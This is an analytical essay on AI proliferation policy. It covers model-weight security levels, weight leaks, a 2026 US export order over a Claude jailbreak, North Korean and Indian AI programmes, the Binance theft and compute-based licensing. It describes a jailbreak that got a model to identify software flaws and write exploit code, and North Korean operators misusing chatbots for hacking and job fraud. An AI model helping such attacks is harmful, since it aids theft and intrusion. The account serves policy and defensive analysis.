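A thief who takes a model's weights gets everything at once, including abilities that the developer never offered to customers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, set out five levels of security. Each level should stop a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
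|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

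Each level adds to the measures of the one below. Developers keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people and programs access them, watch for insider threats, and limit how quickly data can leave their systems, so that copying files as large as a model's weights would take a long time. The highest levels require isolated networks and specially secured hardware. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

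The public promises that METR collected from developers mostly correspond to security level 3 or lower. When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats the measures were meant to stop. A few policies recommend higher levels for more dangerous future models, but such a recommendation is little evidence of the protection a company has today.

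If those statements describe actual practice, a state agency that made a leading model's weights a priority could probably get them. Moving from level 2 to level 3 would keep out criminals but would not much affect China's chances of stealing the weights. Level 4 is the first that should regularly defeat state agencies, so weight security begins to limit proliferation to states at that level. Strict isolation slows the developer's own researchers, which gives a company racing its rivals a reason to delay it.

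### What thieves have taken

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved information about methods and hardware. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers in 2022 and 2023 while setting up a company in China. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The United States prosecuted Ding long after he had taken the files, much as the Netherlands prosecuted Khan after Pakistan had the centrifuge designs.

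Known leaks of model weights began with people who had permission to use them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of its models. Staged access to a model's weights therefore carries a risk of leaks by users that staged access through the developer's servers avoids.

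Intelligence services would have good reason to keep a successful theft secret, so the small number of public cases is poor evidence that thefts are rare. Ideas are also harder to protect than files. In early 2023, a hacker read messages on an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the design of their systems, according to a 2024 New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual without links to a foreign government.

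## The June 2026 order to cut foreign access to two Claude models

American AI developers normally decide which foreigners may use their models, but for 18 days in June 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two Claude models. Paul Triolo, quoted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), says no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

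Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted security partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

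On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone within hours.

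Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because it had few users and the government could approve them by name. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

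### The legal mechanism

The Commerce Department usually publishes a list of the goods and technologies that need an export licence. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

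The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a visiting Brazilian colleague, the law treats the designs as exported to Brazil. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rule.

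Answering a user's question probably does not release the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The essay also doubts that access becomes a release just because distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, as officials could argue. The deemed export rule excludes the compiled version of a program, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

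Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control: the models' weights, particular answers, and all foreign access. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees. The government could arguably also control particular answers if they contained information needed to build restricted hacking tools. To justify a ban on all foreign access, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers.

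The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a specific group of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. Its other basis was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The department had never used that power before, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. A company sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so courts had little time to review it.

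Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the department's November chip rule has since formally removed model weights from the list of controlled items. That eliminated the most obvious alternative, so a future order against a model would need another individual letter or a new rule.

### The dispute over the flaw

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that officials publicly emphasised the jailbreak, which they said gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

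Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, a foreign intelligence service could still get everything this jailbreak offered from a Chinese open-weight model after the jailbreak was blocked. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, although more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

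A nationality ban was also poorly suited to stopping a jailbreak, which works for any user who knows it, including an American criminal. It was better suited to stopping foreign spies. But Anthropic already refused to serve China, and the Chinese companies it accuses of copying had used fraudulent accounts, so an intelligence service could also lie about its agents' nationality.

Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Lutnick, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic promised in return to look for and fix security risks in the models, work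 with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, none of which depends on a user's nationality.

### The request to OpenAI

During the same weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview with about 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, saying it keeps the best tools from security teams and foreign partners.

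OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company had never needed permission, citing the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days after that order, Lutnick had used a different law to impose a licence on Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had reason to treat the request as more than advice, and it delayed general release by almost two weeks although no legal order required it to.

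### What followed the order and what it caused

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Z.ai advertised the model as one that no government could withdraw, and its shares rose over 30 per cent the following Monday.

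The order can't have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because a model of that size can't be trained overnight, but it may have affected the release date. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls the Saturday launch unusual, but suggests that Z.ai wanted to exploit the separate complaint that Anthropic was hostile to open science because it had quietly placed safeguards on AI researchers. The order probably gave Z.ai better publicity, but there is no clear evidence that it brought the launch forward.

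Some countries were also interested in national models before the order. South Korea had a state-backed competition to build one, and Singapore had based its own on Alibaba's Qwen. The order gave supporters of such projects a new argument. Before a G7 meeting, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as a warning about relying on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Japan, however, suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company.

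The most detailed figures on usage come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can switch between many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, compiled weekly shares of its traffic:

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi combined | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
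| Total traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The article concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, which also took share from others, especially DeepSeek and Google. But weekly totals can't show which customers switched to which model. Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, while the four Chinese companies other than Z.ai lost a combined 8.5. The five Chinese companies together held about two-thirds of the traffic throughout, so many of the developers who adopted Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably switched from other Chinese models. Anthropic's traffic was also about a fifth higher in the last week of June than in the week before it launched Fable 5.

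These figures are rough. The zeros for Z.ai leave out an older model that handled about 63 billion tokens a day, according to the same article. OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch, and its figures exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic. Price may explain much of the Chinese lead, since Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48.

Later financial results don't isolate the effect either. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent from the second quarter to the third, reaching $16.8 billion, but growth was slower than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown to stronger rivals, unpopular models and Fable 5's data-retention rules.

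### The argument that denial drives users to rivals

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that orders like this one damage the country that issues them. Companies and governments build their work around a model, so depending on American AI becomes a risk if Washington can remove that model overnight. The easiest substitutes to obtain are Chinese open-weight models, so American companies lose customers while rivals still get the capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the releases after 12 June as deliberate replies to American policy. They also take the earlier chip controls as a warning, because Chinese models came closer to the frontier while those controls were in force.

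They also argue that the ban locked most engineers at American developers out of their own companies' models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order exempted. A narrowing gap also does not prove that the chip controls failed.

Their main point about trust is more convincing, but it concerns customers more than weapons programmes. If a Brazilian bank switches from Claude to GLM-5.2, Anthropic loses revenue and the Brazilian state gains no new capability. But the switch weakens later developer measures, because Anthropic can't screen or monitor a customer who no longer uses its models. American pressure stopped South Korea's nuclear programme because South Korea depended on the United States. A government that often cuts off access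 gives others a reason to become less dependent on it.

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the opposing case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe that a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that controls on a model with strong hacking abilities "could be justifiable" if its safeguards failed.

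A brief suspension makes most sense when the flaw is serious, other available models don't offer the same abilities, and the developer can fix it before customers rebuild their systems around a competitor. By Anthropic's account, the June case did not meet the second condition, because other available models offered the same abilities. Officials may not have known that on 12 June, but they could probably have checked within days by giving the same software to other models. Clear rules would also reduce the loss of trust. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards for such orders, and shortly before the June order Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal power to block dangerous models.

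### Reach, enforcement and cost

The government sent Anthropic a single letter and thereby removed a model from users around the world, most of whom were outside its jurisdiction. This was possible because Anthropic kept control of the weights and could switch off access. The government had no such power over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai reportedly trained entirely on Huawei chips (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*).

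Restricting access by nationality proved impractical. Many companies connect Claude to their own software, so a foreign employee of an American company can use it without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that customers might have to trace every such connection and check which staff and contractors could use it. The government avoided this problem on 26 June by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. This approach works much better for a few hundred known customers than for a public service.

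American users and foreign partners also lost access to both models. Some of those partners had used an earlier Mythos model to find flaws in their own systems. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

It is not known whether the order slowed any state's AI programme, and 18 days was probably too short for an effect to appear. A training run can take months, and the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. Anthropic's other models also stayed online, including Opus, which received most of the requests that Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded.

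## Country cases: North Korea and India

The June order barred all foreign nationals from the two Claude models, so it applied equally to a hacker in Pyongyang and a programmer at an Indian bank. The US government has far more reason to worry about the hacker, because North Korea is under UN sanctions and steals money to pay for weapons. India is an American partner that buys chips and AI services legally. Both countries have "state programmes", but developer measures affect them very differently.

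### What outsiders know about North Korea's programme

Evidence on North Korea is limited, and researchers piece it together from state media, scientific papers, defectors and traces left by hackers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea's AI Development Raises Sanctions Concerns, Report Says* summarises a 2024 study by Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. According to the article, the country founded an AI research institute in 2013, and some of its researchers have worked with scholars in China.

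Kim Il Sung University has an AI institute too. According to The Moscow Times (2025), the institute's director told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that it was sending students and researchers to countries including Russia, and that UN sanctions were a serious obstacle. Even the remark about sanctions is weak evidence, because North Korea wants them lifted and has a reason to complain about the harm they do.

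Published papers are easier to check but are weak evidence of capability. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched for North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023 using about 800 keywords. Some keywords were general statistical methods, so the search also caught papers that had little to do with AI. A paper can show that researchers understand a method, but not that they have the computers to use it on a large scale.

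There is no reliable public count of North Korea's AI chips. Kim thinks sanctions may have hindered purchases. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* names high-performance hardware, internet access and international exchange as the main difficulties. According to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*, Kim also warned that North Korea could rent computing power from cloud companies and urged them to vet customers more carefully, but this warning is not evidence that North Korea has rented any.

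Military uses are even harder to assess. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), Kim Jong Un said at a February 2026 ceremony for 50 new rocket launchers that the weapon used AI. His speech is not evidence of what the AI does or whether it works. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes experiments with autonomous systems and attack drones, some at an early stage.

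North Korea's intelligence service, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, runs many of the country's hackers and is reportedly setting up an AI unit called Research Center 227. Daily NK, citing an unnamed source, says the bureau planned to start with about 90 computer experts and concentrate on hacking programs. If that is right, the unit is meant to build tools for hackers, which takes far less computing than training a frontier model.

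### How its operators use AI

AI and security companies have better evidence because they can see some of what North Korean operators do. Anthropic (2025) described IT workers who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies and send their wages home. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude looked like the work of someone already employed. Most of it was programming, and a tenth was preparation for interviews. North Korea used to spend years training such workers, but the ones Anthropic described apparently could not write basic code or professional emails without help.

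Anthropic calls the workers' dependence on AI complete, which may be too strong, because the company saw only the tasks they brought to Claude and not those they did alone. Still, a worker who has to ask what an emoticon means probably needs help with an American employer's messages. The FBI estimates the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

38 North describes one worker who copied the live subtitles of a job interview into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other companies expressed interest in the worker that day, all offering roles related to AI development. This account comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so nobody else can check it. According to the account, some workers also have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and some look for jobs at AI companies.

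The clearest evidence of downloaded models comes from Genians, a South Korean security software company. In August 2026 it reported on logs from a server used by Kimsuky, a hacking group that it links to the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The hackers had installed three programs for running language models on their own machines and set up a feature that lets a model search a user's documents, which could help them sort through stolen files. They had also collected software for transcribing speech and building AI agents, and saved Korean tutorials on these subjects.

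Genians found no training data or newly trained models, and concluded that the group was learning to fit existing AI into its attacks. The group also used hosted services, including the AI code editor Cursor. One operator wrote a question in Korean about switching off the reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT.

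Much of Kimsuky's output was careless. In Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (2026), analysts found only 11 different documents among the 29 bait files they collected. Some still contained "(temporary value)" where a model had left a gap for a real figure. AI seems to have helped the group produce more bait faster, without much improving its checking. Kimsuky had already used AI-made images in a July 2025 attack on a military-related organisation in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025).

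### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea and named the group TraderTraitor, which it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the analysis firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis had already pointed to the same group.

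IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI did not name individuals or establish exactly how they got in. North Korea denies involvement, and Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

Binance's own preliminary account, which Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises, describes a campaign of almost five months:

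- In June an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets.
- In September they invited another engineer to interview for an invented job and hid malware in the coding test.
- On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers.
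- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script that reached the service that approves withdrawals.

How much AI mattered is in dispute. The day after the theft, before Binance published these details, security specialists told The National that they saw no sign of AI involvement (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, later argued that the new element was the victim's own AI tool. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions did not require a language model.

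Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more weight on AI. In Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, he says AI can now search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could, and he expects more such thefts. These attackers, however, relied mainly on deceiving employees and using their access, so Zhao's point doesn't describe this attack well, though it may be true in general. AI may have helped them write the malware, but there is no public evidence that it did. Segal's reading fits the known facts better, and it implies that denying North Korea every frontier model would probably not have prevented the theft.

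The theft may matter more as a source of money. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). That leaves about $3.5 billion before the cost of laundering, which would cover a $1 billion training run. But North Korea would still have to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips, or rent them without being recognised, and find people who could run them together. It is therefore limited mainly by what its money can buy, and supplier controls and sanctions affect that more than any rule for AI developers.

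### What account screening can stop

Developers can limit North Korea's use of hosted models by checking who opens an account and monitoring what customers do. In October 2024, a group that infects programmers' computers through fake job interviews created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending any requests. The group still developed new malware without Claude and compromised more than 140 victims.

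Screening caught the IT workers much later, after they had used Claude to get and keep jobs. Anthropic found their accounts through public reports and tips from other companies. Even a perfect check on new customers can miss attackers who take over someone else's account. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that criminals had stolen a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If Binance's internal tool ran on an outside developer's model, that developer would have seen requests from Binance, a legitimate customer.

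None of these measures affects downloaded models. The programs on Kimsuky's server can run models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen without an internet connection, so their developers can't see the requests or ban the user. Downloaded models are also now good enough for much of what North Korean operators have used AI for. Kimi K2.6 scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, which was a leading model when Anthropic reported on the IT workers, so a ban that might have made a worker lose a job then would matter much less today.

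Screening can still deny Kimsuky the newest abilities until open-weight models catch up. That will take longer if the group can run only small models, though it might try to rent more powerful computers. American sanctions already forbid US companies to serve North Korea, so a cloud provider's difficulty is recognising that a customer is North Korean. The November chip rule adds little here, because running even Kimi K3 takes far fewer chips than the rule's threshold.

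| Route | What is known of North Korea's use | Developer measure | What remains if the measure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Institutes and papers, but no known frontier model | Keeping methods secret | Published research and study abroad |
| Distillation | No public case | Screening and hidden reasoning | Open models that other developers have distilled |
| Obtaining weights | Downloaded models; no public case of theft from a frontier developer | Security, checks on staff and limits on open release | Models already published, and releases by other countries' developers |
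| Paid access | Accounts for Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor | Screening and bans | Downloaded models |

Security against theft may be the most valuable measure developers can take against North Korea. North Korean workers apply for jobs at AI companies, and North Korean hackers spent months working towards one cryptocurrency exchange's wallets. If they stole the weights of a leading model, they would gain abilities that no published model would offer for several months, and they could run a few copies without a large data centre. Checking the identity of remote staff would help protect the weights, although developers usually discuss these checks as a way to prevent hiring fraud.

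### India's programme

India's programme is much easier to study because the government publishes its budgets. The cabinet launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore, according to New Kerala's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs, Indigenous Models* (2026). This is a little over $1 billion, spread over five years.

Spending has been much slower than that total suggests. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) gives these figures:

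| Financial year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2024–25, spent | ₹19 crore |
| 2025–26, original budget | ₹2,000 crore |
| 2025–26, revised estimate | ₹800 crore |
| 2026–27, budget | ₹1,000 crore |

If the government spends everything it has budgeted, it will have used less than 18 per cent of the five-year total after three years. This year's budget is roughly $110 million, about a tenth of what a single frontier training run may cost by 2027.

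The mission mostly subsidises access to chips that private companies own. More than 38,000 GPUs are available at ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* puts this at about a third of the global average price. At ₹65 an hour, a month on a thousand GPUs, which could train Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model, would cost about half a million dollars.

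Training a frontier model would be harder for India. Its 38,000 GPUs fall within Barnett's range for such a run, but they are spread across 14 providers and six cities, as Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports, and many projects share them.

The government received more than 500 proposals to build Indian models and chose 12 developers. They include the startups Sarvam AI, Soket AI and Gnani AI, the larger companies Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering university IIT Bombay. BharatGen's Param2 model handles 22 Indian languages. Construction World reports that some of the new models beat leading frontier models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. That would make them useful in India, but it doesn't show that they are near the frontier in general ability.

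Takshashila puts the compute subsidy at over ₹1,100 crore, more than 85 per cent of which has gone to Indian generative models. The subsidy is larger than the ₹819 crore the whole mission expected to spend by March 2026, so the government has probably committed part of it but not yet paid it.

India also has military AI projects. The Ministry of Defence created a Defence AI Council in 2019 and presented 75 AI products in 2022. As with Kim Jong Un's rocket launcher, the presentation does not show how well the products work or how widely the armed forces use them.

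India's AI computing capacity depends on foreign chips. In March 2026 the IT ministry described GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The ministry did not name the country, but US export controls can apply to India's supply whether it meant Taiwan or the United States.

### Why India is not an obvious target

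India builds models, and its companies can download open-weight ones or pay for American services. American accusations of covert distillation have mostly concerned Chinese companies. An Indian bank that applies for a Claude account under its own name should pass screening, and better security against theft would not reduce its access. Staged release might delay the bank by weeks. If every developer measure in the first section's table worked as intended, India would still have most of the AI capabilities it has now, unless developers stopped publishing weights.

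Only measures aimed at India itself, such as limits on chips or a ban by nationality, would slow it much. The United States has little reason to want such measures. American companies would lose customers, and Indian banks and software firms would lose tools for finding flaws in their own systems. The United States also wants India as a partner, as it did in 2008, when it sought a nuclear exemption for India.

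The best argument for some restriction on chip sales to India is that the chips could end up in China. The AI diffusion rule would have capped India's chip imports. Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software trade association, objected that the rule restricted India along with about 150 other countries, even though India belongs to the Quad, a partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. Shekhar accepts controls on countries that help China get around the rules, as long as the United States has evidence against them.

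Shekhar proposes that Washington offer India chips and support in return for cooperation on AI safety, data sharing or market access. A cap gives India less reason to cooperate. The proposal, which resembles Belfield's chip agreement, would benefit Indian technology companies and also give Washington a way to influence how India secures its chips and models.

### The June order and the case for national models

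An opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, described the June order as a shift in American policy from restricting chips to restricting the models themselves. The article presented the order as paradoxical, because American leadership in AI rests partly on the foreign talent that the order shut out. Indians are especially exposed to such a rule because they receive most of America's H-1B visas for skilled workers, and the order did not exempt people on those visas.

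The order gave Indian supporters of national models a concrete example, but their programme predates it. By then, the IndiaAI Mission was more than two years old, its developers had presented their first models in February, and the government had set the 2026–27 budget. The next budget, due in February 2027, will be the first chance to see whether the supporters' argument has increased funding.

National models would also only partly protect India. A model built for Indian languages can serve a government office, but it can't replace Fable 5 for a security team looking for obscure software flaws. In June, the team's nearest substitute was probably a Chinese open-weight model, which might worry the Indian government, given its disputes with Beijing.

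Running Indian models on American-designed chips still leaves India dependent on the United States, but the United States would take longer to exploit that dependence. Anthropic switched off its models within hours, whereas if the United States stopped chip sales, the GPUs already in Mumbai and Hyderabad would keep working for years, unless they contained the shutdown firmware that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

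### Motive, compute, talent and leverage

In documented cases, North Korea uses AI mainly to earn money and collect intelligence. Existing models are good enough for much of that, so it can benefit from AI without a frontier programme of its own. India wants models that work in its languages and that no foreign government can withdraw. It can't meet the second aim by renting American models, however good or cheap they become.

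India and North Korea also face different limits on compute. India can buy chips legally but has chosen to spend little, while North Korea has stolen plenty of money but can't spend it freely. Suppose each country put $110 million into matching a model that costs $1 billion today, and costs fell threefold a year. India would wait about two years. If sanctions meant that North Korea's money bought only a tenth as much computing, North Korea would wait about four. These figures are illustrative and assume that both countries have engineers who can manage a large training run.

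India has many engineers with experience using thousands of chips at once, or could train them, though many work abroad. North Korea has capable programmers but few ways to give them that experience. Studying in Russia or working at a foreign AI company under a false name might help.

The United States has more leverage over India than over North Korea, though it has less reason to deny India AI capabilities. India could lose chips, cloud services, visas and export markets, so an American threat would carry weight. North Korea has almost no trade with the United States and is already under heavy sanctions, so the United States has little left to threaten it with. Measures against North Korea therefore have to withhold the AI capability itself, and they fail when a developer in another country publishes an equivalent.

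An Indian developer could one day release a powerful open-weight model. North Korean hackers could download it as easily as a Chinese model, much as Pakistan's bomb programme drew on Chinese designs. American policy may therefore depend less on what India can obtain than on what Indian developers release, and the United States would need India's cooperation to influence those releases.

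## Private developers: licensing, open models and the limits of domestic law

The United States can bind its own developers by law without another government's cooperation. How much the law achieves depends on the kind of developer. A large company has known executives, big data centres and revenue from which it can pay fines, while a smaller developer may fall outside the law's definitions. A government can stop someone from publishing a model's weights, but after publication it can only punish the publisher. Individuals who download the weights are the hardest to find.

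### Licensing by training compute

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The best-known detailed plan is in a March 2024 report that the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. It proposed a new federal agency to license the training and release of models above a certain level of training compute. Training above a second, higher level would be illegal. The report also urged the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

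Much of the reaction concerned the numbers, including a suggested ceiling just above the compute used for GPT-4. Gladstone replied that every numerical threshold in the report was an example to show how an agency could calculate a consistent set. It had left the choice of thresholds to the agency because any specific number might soon be out of date.

Suppose a law covers training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁷ to train. By the arrival formula, better algorithms would bring that ability below the threshold in 2.1 years if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, or in one year if they cut it tenfold. To keep the ability covered for five years at the faster rate, the agency would have to lower the threshold to 10²² operations. Eight H100 chips could perform that many in about five weeks, so the law would then apply to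 many university laboratories.

A fixed threshold can miss dangerous models and, as chips get cheaper, also cover harmless developers. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, they will cost about $19 million in five years, so the law will cover more and more companies that are far from the frontier.

California's legislature faced both problems with Senate Bill 1047, which used the 10²⁶ threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how legislators added a second test, $100 million in computing costs, to keep smaller developers out. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came mainly from reasoning longer before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming,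 and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

### What binds developers now

California's later law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, but each company chooses how strong that security will be. A company can therefore comply fully while committing only to stop criminals, even though an intelligence service might still be able to steal its weights.

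New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The California and New York laws let the state fine developers that fail to meet their duties, but neither lets officials stop a training run or a release.

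The European Union has more power under its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights for free. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue and make them restrict or withdraw a model. A withdrawal would end the developer's own distribution in Europe but would not remove copies already downloaded.

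### The federal bills of December 2026

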